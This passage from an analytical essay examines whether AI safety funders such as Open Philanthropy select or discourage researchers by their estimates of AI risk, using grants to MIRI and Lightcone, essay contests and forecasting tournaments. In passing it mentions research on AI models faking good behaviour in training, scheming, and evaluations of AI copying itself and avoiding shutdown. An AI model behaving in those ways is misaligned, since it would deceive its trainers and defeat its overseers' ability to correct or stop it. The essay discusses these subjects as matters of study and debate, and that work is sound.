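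His explanation concerns association, not Lightcone's estimate of AI risk. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and many people with very high risk estimates publish there. A rule against funding the community around LessWrong therefore takes money away from upward dissenters more than from other people, even if the donor doesn't object to their estimates.

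Habryka also argued that the exits shut out conclusions about AI. People who studied digital minds had often chosen the subject because of how they expected AI to develop. In the same discussion, another participant suggested paying AI systems to reveal any goals their developers didn't want them to have, which would require some idea of what such systems prefer. If a researcher thinks this is the best way to prevent an AI takeover, a donor who refuses to fund the topic is in effect refusing to fund that researcher's view of the risk. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies to any funder with priorities. The researcher could still have published the view and kept a grant for other work.

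Lightcone might instead have lost the money because Habryka persistently criticised the donor. He told Moskovitz that he thought the combined work of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was bad for the world. Retaliation seems less likely, however, because other organisations that had said nothing hostile lost money under the same policy, and Moskovitz later backed Lightcone Commons, which Habryka designed.

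Lightcone Infrastructure survived on other donations, but in a later appeal it said it needed about $2 million to get through the next year. Losing the grant evidently didn't make the organisation quieter about the dangers of AI. By the time of the appeal, its projects included the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress is very fast.

### The partial reversal

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, including macrostrategy, case by case. Berger didn't think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was already working with more donors who could pay for such projects.

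Muehlhauser, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, had made a similar point about conservative policy groups. He confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some of this advocacy, though he described the limits as fuzzy. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available from other donors, and that his team hadn't found enough good projects. That may be true, but the shortage could itself be a result of the largest donor's preferences, because people are less likely to start an organisation in an area that donor is known to avoid.

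The reversal shows that a refusal needn't be permanent. But it took about 16 months, longer than many grants to individual researchers last, and it didn't cover rationality community building or the work on animals.

### No known case over a risk estimate

The recorded losses were tied to topics, political associations or links to a community. The reports of fear mostly concerned criticism of methods, of the movement or of its leading figures. None of these cases involves a researcher who lost a grant for publishing an unusually high or low risk estimate. People who cite them as evidence about risk estimates have to assume that a funder or colleague who resents one kind of disagreement will also resent an unusual estimate.

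There is some reason to doubt this, at least for people who think the risk is higher than their funder does. Yudkowsky suspects that people who describe the danger more mildly than he does are often thinking about what they can say in polite company. Muehlhauser answered that his first-hand view since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He gave more weight to other people's opinions and to general uncertainty, so his overall view was more agnostic. He also thought that people who were sure of catastrophe should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly". Researchers who feared losing a grant for being too alarmed therefore had encouragement to speak from at least one person at Open Philanthropy. He was speaking only for himself, though, and said nothing comparable there about people who think the risk is low.

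The lack of a known case is only modest evidence of tolerance, since funders rarely explain refusals. Suppose 30 grantees (an invented number) had publicly stated unusual estimates and none had reported losing a grant over it. If every such loss became public, the chance of losing a grant this way would probably be no higher than about 10%. If only a third became public, that limit would be nearly 30%. Neither figure covers people who never received a grant or who kept their estimates private.

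### The missing denominator

Even careful testimony can't show how common the fear is. The ten or so contributors to *Doing EA Better* would be less than 1% of a field of 1,100 people, but they reported that many others agreed with them privately and wouldn't say so publicly. People also thanked Cremer and Kemp privately and asked not to be named. These private supporters could be a few dozen people or half the field.

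A survey could settle this, but no published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether fear of a funder has stopped them from stating a risk estimate. General questions about whether people feel free to criticise wouldn't distinguish someone who is afraid to attack Moskovitz from someone who is afraid to say that AI risk is 1%. A better survey would ask, "In the past two years, have you withheld or changed a public estimate of AI risk because you thought it could affect your funding?" People who answered yes could say whether their real estimate was higher or lower than the one they gave.

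A random sample of 200 people from a field of 1,100 would give a useful answer. If 10% said yes, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But a survey of only current grantees would miss people the funder had refused and people who had left the field, who are the most likely to have been penalized for their views.

Frightened people might also distrust the survey. Researchers who study sensitive subjects sometimes ask each person to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" was truthful. If 58% say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 points, and the other 8 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 16%.

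This protection makes the result much less precise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so a result of 16% could mean that almost nobody was censoring themselves or that nearly a third of the field was. Even if all 1,100 people answered, the margin would still be about 5 points. In a field this small, a survey that fully protects respondents can detect widespread fear but cannot easily measure fear that affects one researcher in twenty.

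## Whether funding selects researchers who share the funder's estimate

If employers and funders mostly select people who share the prevailing estimate of AI risk, AI safety researchers will look close to unanimous even if they all speak freely. A survey that every one of them answered honestly would still miss the people who never entered the field.

### Hidden dissent and missing dissent

Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think the usual risk estimate is wrong, and a third of them, or 10 people, say so publicly. Of the 70 who accept the estimate, 80%, or 56 people, speak up. Someone who reads everything the field publishes will find 10 dissenters among 66 people, about 15%, which is half the true share. An anonymous poll corrects this because the 20 silent dissenters can answer it safely.

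Suppose nobody is afraid to speak, and half of 200 grant applicants disagree with the funder's estimate. The funder supports 40 of the 100 who agree and 20 of the 100 who disagree, so dissenters make up a third of the 60 grantees. An anonymous poll of the grantees would also find that a third disagree, but it wouldn't show that the applicants were evenly split.

Small preferences for people who agree with the funder add up, because a career involves several selection decisions. If agreeing doubles a person's chances of entering a training programme, of winning a first grant and of renewing it, an evenly split group ends up with eight people who agree for every one who doesn't. Even if agreeing raises the chances by only 25% at each of five stages, dissenters fall from half the group to about a quarter.

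Even if most AI safety researchers share the funder's estimate of the risk, that doesn't prove the funder prefers such researchers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine-learning researchers, 800 think the risk is negligible. If 2% of those 800 and 25% of the other 200 want to work on AI safety, the applicants will be 16 sceptics and 50 worried people. Before any grantmaker has read a proposal, sceptics make up 24% of the applicants, compared with 80% of the whole group.

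### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky (2025) made the most direct accusation that Open Philanthropy's estimates controlled its funding, and he thinks those estimates of AI risk were too low. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argued that two bad beliefs had steered its funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022: that human-level AI was probably at least 30 years away, and that the chance of utter ruin was below 10%. He made a similar charge against effective altruists in Oxford.

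Yudkowsky was an outsider and asked insiders to prove him wrong. He would accept evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funds, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views, but not that staff had discussed such views or invited dissenters to give talks. This standard is sensible if the worry is selection, since dissenters who can't fund anyone won't change who works in the field.

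Yudkowsky set the cutoff at ChatGPT's release because he thinks it changed which opinions people could hold without attracting contempt. He suspects that Open Philanthropy had adopted the opinions that would get the best overall reaction from the people it cared about. If so, a change of view after 2022 would be weak evidence of how it had reached the earlier one.

Yudkowsky offered two reports as evidence. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain and evolution, and gave a median date of about 2050. Joe Carlsmith's report put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 5%. Yudkowsky also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both reports were representative. By his account, they said that the chances of funding for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, would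 depend on views like these, and that MIRI should address them if it wanted money.

This recollection is the most serious part of the charge because it describes a funder telling an applicant which premises to argue from. But it is one person's memory of undated conversations, and the funder's staff may have meant their comments as friendly advice.

One detailed reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* came from a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley while Open Philanthropy funded it. The researcher agreed that, if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation in 2020, a 30-year median and about a 10% chance of ruin would be fair, but didn't think these beliefs made much difference to technical grants. The researcher had once asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion, and the staff member refused to give one because they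 didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. This is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky remembers, though both accounts could be true of different staff.

Another reply said that many staff had shorter timelines and higher risk estimates than the two reports, and that most of the AI safety money was aimed at scenarios in which AI came early and was dangerous. A funder can focus on those scenarios even if it thinks they are unlikely. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that AI arrives within 15 years, and that a grant made now does 20 times as much good if that happens, because other people will have time to do the work if AI comes late. The early scenario then accounts for 69% of the expected value of its grants. For a funder that puts the chance at 50%, the figure is 95%. The two funders' probabilities differ by a factor of five, but they might still fund many of the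 same projects.

That depends heavily on the invented multiplier of 20. If a grant does only five times as much good in the early scenario, the shares are 36% and 83%, and the two funders would probably choose quite different work.

### Karnofsky's range

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, replied that he had spent significant time on what it should do if AI were ten, five or three years away. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, since many of them wanted less policy work and wanted Open Philanthropy to give money away quickly.

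In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who was confident that the odds of an AI takeover were under 10% or over 90%. That is a good answer to the charge on risk, because he ran the AI grants and had publicly rejected the low estimate that supposedly guided them. Yudkowsky, who thought disaster was very likely, didn't find the statement helpful.

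Karnofsky's reply on timelines supports Yudkowsky's position more than Open Philanthropy's. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and wrote that he would struggle to see where someone was coming from if they said it was under 10% or over 50%. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, so in 2021 he would have been puzzled by a researcher who held his present view. Nobody has shown that such a researcher lost a grant, but that view could easily have counted against an applicant when staff assessed their judgment.

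Karnofsky said in his defence that very few people had made comparably specific forecasts that now look better, and he credited Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, as an exception. He may well be right, but such forecasters would also be rare in a field that had already filtered out people with short timelines.

Some of Open Philanthropy's own research did point towards faster progress. Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI could speed up its own development appeared two months after ChatGPT. Someone who worked on the model said that the basic argument was in place by December 2021 and that a nearly final report was ready well before ChatGPT, which suggests that the organisation did not wait until it was safe to change its line. Paying staff to develop an argument for over a year is a real commitment of money, though small next to the grants.

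The charge against Oxford is weaker. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked colleagues there to each draw a curve of when they expected human-level AI, without seeing one another's. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%, exactly at Yudkowsky's threshold.

One participant also recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that talking openly would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If this is accurate, the advisers hid their view for reasons unrelated to their income, and the published reports made the funder's circle look more doubtful about short timelines than it was.

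Several of the best-informed replies came from people who had worked for Open Philanthropy or on projects it funded. They were well placed to know whether the funder favored researchers who shared its estimate, but if it did, they are the people it would have kept. An applicant it rejected in 2019 might remember the period differently.

Yudkowsky expects that selection and self-interest both played a part, but declined to say how much each contributed. As an example, he cited superforecasters who had supposedly given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter pointed out that the published forecast implied at least 5%.

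The forecasters also expected much less of AI than Open Philanthropy did. Cotra's report had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while the superforecasters, writing in 2022, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. People trying to please Open Philanthropy would presumably have given estimates closer to its own. Yudkowsky answered that the funder might welcome disagreement only from people less alarmed than it was, and pointed to the winners of an essay contest it had run. But he also said he should think it somewhat more likely that the forecasters had been honest and wrong.

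### What Open Philanthropy paid MIRI, and why

MIRI is a good test of the charge that Open Philanthropy's funding selects researchers who share its estimate of AI risk, because MIRI's estimate was far higher and Open Philanthropy published reasons for its grants.

| Year | Grant | Period | How staff explained the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong doubts about the research, outweighed by other benefits |
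| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive expert review, and less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

With Open Philanthropy's separate $150,000 for a retraining programme, these come to about $14.8 million.

In 2016 four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy concluded that the output was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. It decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Through this selection, the field got fewer people who would probably have shared MIRI's outlook, although nobody at MIRI hid an opinion.

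The staff, at least in writing, counted MIRI's unusually high estimate of the probability of catastrophic accidents in its favour, because they thought some researchers should concentrate on how standard methods could fail. The advisers agreed that MIRI's main research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. So MIRI was rated lower for being badly prepared for short timelines, which is the reverse of what one would expect from Yudkowsky's account. MIRI has since come to a similar view of the work, concluding that technical research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster (MIRI 2024).

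Open Philanthropy wrote these reasons for publication, and MIRI's staff checked them first, so they may not be the real ones. Parts of them do support Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy said it had chosen $500,000 as the figure that would most accurately signal its attitude, and complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject. Both remarks suggest that it cared about outside opinion. It also counted it in MIRI's favour that MIRI's values were close to its own, especially on effective altruism. A funder that does this is selecting for outlook, even if it ignores risk estimates.

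Open Philanthropy's funding for MIRI still grew quickly. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy's staff were still sceptical of MIRI's research as a whole, but now aimed to cover about half of its budget. MIRI (2020) put Open Philanthropy's share at roughly 60% for 2020 and 2021.

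By then a committee was setting the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and trusted outside advisers each voted on how to divide a fixed budget. The organisation averaged the votes to leave room for individual judgment. If four members want to give a group $5 million and a fifth wants to give it $20 million, the group gets $8 million, which is $3 million more than it would get by majority vote. That gives a single member close to the power over money that Yudkowsky asked to see, provided that the member shares his views. The committee may not have had such a member, because it was a small set of people close to the funder.

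The absence of later Open Philanthropy grants to MIRI doesn't show that Open Philanthropy refused to fund it. MIRI scaled back its research and said that, after the support it received in 2020 and 2021, it hadn't needed to raise money for some time. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve. By then it was campaigning for governments to halt frontier AI research, and it didn't know whether its previous funders would pay for that.

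MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz. The gift came in early 2026, soon after Yudkowsky publicly accused Open Philanthropy of funding the field on the basis of absurd beliefs. It was about two thirds as large as all the earlier grants combined. Under Yudkowsky's rule it doesn't count, because it came after ChatGPT. It was also Moskovitz's own gift, so it is weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving's staff choose grantees. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the main donor now withholds money from people who think the risk is very high.

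MIRI's funding record refutes the strong claim that funders with low estimates of AI risk shut out researchers with high ones. But a funder's estimate may still affect how much it gives. A funder who shared MIRI's view of the danger would probably have given it more than $500,000 in 2016.

### The charge that money breeds alarm

Other critics suspect the opposite bias, in which a donor who pays people to work on catastrophic risk fills the field with people who believe the risk is real and gives them a reason to keep believing it.

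The best-documented statement of a similar concern is in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published soon after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. It quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming" (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals) with the 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. They warned that researchers worried about AI may over-interpret what AI systems do, and that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers. In the quoted passage, they blamed confirmation bias and groupthink and didn't mention money. Transformer added that donors close to effective altruism pay for much of the field. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so it helped pay for this criticism.

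Transformer describes a system in which a young researcher can train, find a grant and publish without leaving the community. MATS, the training programme, has an acceptance rate almost as low as Harvard's. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the forum, they need the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough. Conference review takes at least three months, which feels very long to people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

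Researchers can be selected for a shared estimate of AI risk without anyone screening for it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. People who know each other through LessWrong tend to have read the same arguments, so when they hire people they know, they also tend to hire people who agree with them.

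The clearest effect of money that Transformer describes is on which topics researchers study. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked that colleagues had taken up mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network computes its answers) because students need advisers, funders need grant recipients and there is free pizza. A researcher can switch topics to get funding without changing their mind about whether AI will kill everyone.

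The order of events is also evidence against the idea that funding created the alarm about AI. MIRI was writing about the danger in 2001, and its conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff helped persuade them to look into AI risk. Grants may still have multiplied the number of alarmed people later.

The gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk is consistent with funding making researchers more alarmed, but it is equally consistent with worried people choosing the field, or with people becoming more worried as they learn more. Much of the field also works for companies where the pressure is to express less alarm. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

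Yudkowsky and the people who think the field is too alarmed could both be partly right. Suppose 100 applicants include 30 with very low risk estimates, 40 in the middle and 30 with very high ones, and the funder is twice as likely to support those in the middle. The middle group makes up 40% of applicants but 57% of funded researchers, while each extreme falls from 30% to 21%. The average estimate may hardly change, so anyone who checked only whether the field was too worried or too relaxed would find nothing wrong. Karnofsky's range of 10% to 90% is wide enough to make this effect mild for risk, but his 2021 range for timelines was much narrower.

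### Groups that campaign for a pause

A funder that selected against high risk estimates would presumably avoid groups that want AI development to stop. The documented refusal, however, came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, not the dominant funder. PauseAI US (2024), which organises protests and lobbies Congress for a treaty to pause frontier AI, appealed for donations after getting nothing in the fund's main round. It had previously received several of the fund's smaller grants, and was fully funded only until the end of the year.

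Disagreement about the danger is an unlikely explanation, because Jaan Tallinn, whose money the fund was distributing, wants limits on AI. Some commenters wondered about his investments in AI companies, but others replied that he generally doesn't vote on the fund's grants. A year later, the fund offered MIRI $1.6 million in matching money while MIRI was calling for a halt. The evaluators may have disliked protests, or this particular group.

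PauseAI US needed about $150,000 for six months. At that rate, Moskovitz's gift to MIRI would have funded it for more than 30 years. Small donors can rescue a group of that size, and one donor gave it $90,000 after reading its appeal for funds. The same donor was disappointed that all the big funders still concentrated on technical safety.

Open Philanthropy has little record of funding such groups. Its *Future of Life Institute General Support* records a $100,000 grant to the institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The grant came years before the letter, and staff had reservations about the institute's plans even then, so the grant isn't evidence of support for a pause.

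Grantmakers can also share the campaigners' fears but doubt their methods. Luke Muehlhauser, who is alarmed about superintelligence, argued in lukeprog's quick takes that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. If he turned down a protest group for that reason, the field would lose some of its most alarmed members over a disagreement about tactics.

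### Telling selection from persuasion

People who accept the funder's estimate may have heard good arguments for it. To find out whether a field's average estimate rose because people changed their minds or because they were replaced, someone would have to follow individuals over time. Suppose the average risk estimate in a field of 100 people rises from 10% to 16% over several years. Sixty people stay, and their average rises from 10% to 12%. The other 40, who also averaged 10%, leave and are replaced by 40 people who average 22%. Changed minds then account for 1.2 of the 6 percentage points, and turnover accounts for the other 4.8.

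The funder isn't responsible for all the turnover, because the newcomers may have changed their minds before they applied, or the whole public may have become more worried. The most useful data would therefore be the estimates of everyone who applies, including those who are rejected. Applicants could give their estimates to a third party that kept them from the reviewers, since otherwise many would write whatever they thought the funder wanted. If the funder supported 40% of applicants who agreed with it and 20% of those who didn't, as in the earlier example, about 80 applicants of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% would take more than 1,000 of each. Researchers would also need an independent measure of the proposals' quality, in case people who disagreed with the funder wrote worse ones.

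Applicants who only just succeeded could then be compared with those who only just failed, a year or two later.

The successful and unsuccessful applicants should have had similar estimates beforehand. If only the successful group has since moved towards the funder's view, the grants have changed people's minds, and selection can't explain the difference.

If grantees moved towards the funder's estimate after being funded, that wouldn't show that good arguments had persuaded them. Yudkowsky describes Open Philanthropy's staff as earnest people who drifted towards beliefs that their funders and friends liked. The same could happen to grantees, who would sincerely report having been convinced. Giving unsuccessful applicants the same reading and seminars would help separate the effect of the arguments from that of the funding. If these applicants moved just as far without the salary, the arguments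 probably caused the change.

It is too late to collect most of this for the years before ChatGPT. Ord's eight curves from 2017 are valuable because he recorded them before anyone knew how things would turn out. One participant in Yudkowsky's thread wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't state openly. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and publishing it lets the writer keep the text private now and prove later what it said. Researchers who published hashes of their beliefs when they applied for a grant, and every year afterwards, would leave a record of whether they had changed their minds.

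## Dissent that the funder paid for

Open Philanthropy has also paid people to dispute its view of AI. In 2023 it gave $300,000 in prizes for challenges to its estimates, and it gave millions to an institute whose forecasters were far less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff. These payments are probably the best evidence that the funder tolerates disagreement, though many of the recipients didn't depend on it for a living.

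### The Future Fund's offer

Another funder, FTX's Future Fund, had the idea first. On 23 September 2022 it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, thought outsiders hadn't examined its assumptions closely enough. He wrote that it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus on AI even more.

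Beckstead published the fund's probabilities and how far an entrant would have to move them. He used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean, roughly, AI that could cheaply replace people in any job.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI comes by 2070, loss of control over it ruins humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
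| AGI comes by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI comes by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no larger prize |

People who thought the fund underestimated the danger had a harder task under these rules. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and a good argument raises or lowers them by some factor. To win the largest prize on the first claim, a sceptic had to lower the fund's odds by a factor of 5.7, while someone who thought the danger greater had to raise them by a factor of 17.

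The fund would judge the entries itself. Beckstead conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. He therefore arranged for a separate jury of superforecasters, chosen by the forecasting company Good Judgment. If the jury thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that person at least $200,000.

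FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead then told contestants that they were very unlikely to get any money. So nobody found out whether the fund would have paid $1.5 million to someone who persuaded it that AI was relatively unimportant.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy announced a smaller successor to the Future Fund's contest before the end of 2022. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched it on 10 March in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, with a deadline of 31 May and $225,000 in prizes for six winners. They accepted anything posted since 23 September 2022, partly so that people who had started entries for the Future Fund would still publish them. Entrants had to address either how likely AGI was by 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI came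 by 2070.

The judges worked for Open Philanthropy and disagreed widely. They put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, and the chance of catastrophe at about 5% to 50%. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, considered outside judges but decided against them. Open Philanthropy wanted essays that would change its own thinking, and he thought an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view.

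The philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks many effective altruists greatly exaggerate existential risks, had asked about the choice of judges for Open Philanthropy's essay contest. One reader took him to be suggesting that a more varied group would have more accurate opinions, in which case Open Philanthropy shouldn't base its grants on its own staff's views. Another replied that the contest was meant to inform the staff, who could best judge whether it had. That seems right for a contest, but it also means an essay could win only by impressing the people it criticised.

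The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) named the winners on 29 September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

| Prize | Winner | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AGI in the next 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become capable and dangerous |
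| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is less than 1% likely to fake good behaviour in training by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates should start from how often comparable catastrophes and takeovers have happened |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that imitates people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Most plausible futures are safer than the average estimate suggests |

Readers had already praised the essay on interest rates by Halperin and his co-authors for contradicting the movement's research on timelines. The strength of its argument depends on how accurate the markets are. One commenter later pointed out that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually large returns by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected.

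Pope was answering people who fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. They often point out that humans changed slowly for a very long time and then took over the planet. Pope argued that most of what early humans learned was lost when they died, until culture let them pass it on. AI developers already train their models on accumulated human knowledge, so he did not expect a similar leap.

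Wheaton argued that a model would fake good behaviour only if it had developed long-term goals of its own, and realised it was in training, before it understood what its trainers wanted. He thought it would probably understand this first.

Bates objected to using one number for each step on the path to catastrophe. Suppose there are six steps, and a forecaster thinks each is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 90%. Using the average, 55%, for every step gives a risk of 2.8%. But in the typical case, with three steps at 20% and three at 90%, the risk is only 0.6%. A few very dangerous possibilities pull the average up. A funder should still plan around the 2.8%, because it accounts for those possibilities. Bates's point is therefore more useful for working out which future we are in than for deciding whether to worry.

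The judges sometimes gave prizes to essays that argued clearly for conclusions they rejected. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried, Schukraft said he wouldn't interpret the essays as "collectively moving our views a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, since the judges had wanted the best challenges to their worldview. Another reader was upset that the announcement made Open Philanthropy look less concerned just when the problem had become most urgent.

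The contest is good evidence that staff would pay for an argument that their risk estimate was too high, but much weaker evidence that such an argument would change what they funded.

### The forecasting tournament

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than AI experts had. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

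Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament. But in December 2022, soon after it ended and about seven months before the institute published the results, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for the institute's future research. The grants totaled $6.3 million over three years, 28 times what the six essay winners received.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They made forecasts alone and then in groups, and the organisers rewarded accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Even so, the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts on AI hardly converged.

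Some participants thought the organisers had overstated how much debate took place. One recalled that their group hardly argued and that most superforecasters didn't engage with the arguments in depth. Another, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many people had treated Toby Ord's 10% estimate as the extreme view and hadn't wanted to go above it. If so, people were holding back high estimates in a tournament that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded, and fear of looking foolish can have that effect without a donor. A sceptical participant felt pressure in the other direction, and compared the long series of questions about extinction to a push poll, a survey that tries to influence the people who answer it.

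### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a later study in which the institute gave people more time to argue. Open Philanthropy funded the study, which took place in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 worried experts. Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had suggested the worried experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, writing forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

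| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

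An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Persuasion explains only part of the 5-point fall among the worried. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and think there is a 20% chance that some warning sign appears by 2030. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the sign appears and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't.

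One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Sceptics mostly wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, while worried participants gave more weight to long theoretical arguments.

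Both sides also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, although wanting to fit in could also explain it. If people do use their colleagues' opinions as evidence, a researcher who hides a low estimate misleads even colleagues who aren't afraid themselves. They will think the field agrees more than it does, and may adjust their own estimates to match.

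80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) pointed out that the two groups agreed far more about the long run. Many sceptics thought their own numbers were worryingly high. One thought governments should respond in the same way to a 25% chance of disaster and a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". This kind of sceptic disputes Open Philanthropy's estimate but not the need for somebody to fund AI safety.

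### How the forecasts have fared

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

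The largest surprise was the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' figure is closer to the 1% that Yudkowsky remembered than to the commenter's correction.

This doesn't settle who was right about the danger. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like nuclear weapons and clean energy. Accurate forecasters were no more likely than others to give high or low estimates of existential risk. The next large set of answers comes in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

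The sceptics' record of forecasting AI progress is still a reason to trust their risk estimates somewhat less, because some of those estimates depended on AI advancing slowly. It isn't a reason to dismiss them, since sceptics in the later study put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 near 0.1% even though they expected very powerful AI this century.

### Reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Twelve of them let it publish their comments, and their estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Seven estimates were below Carlsmith's own estimate of 5%, and five were above it.

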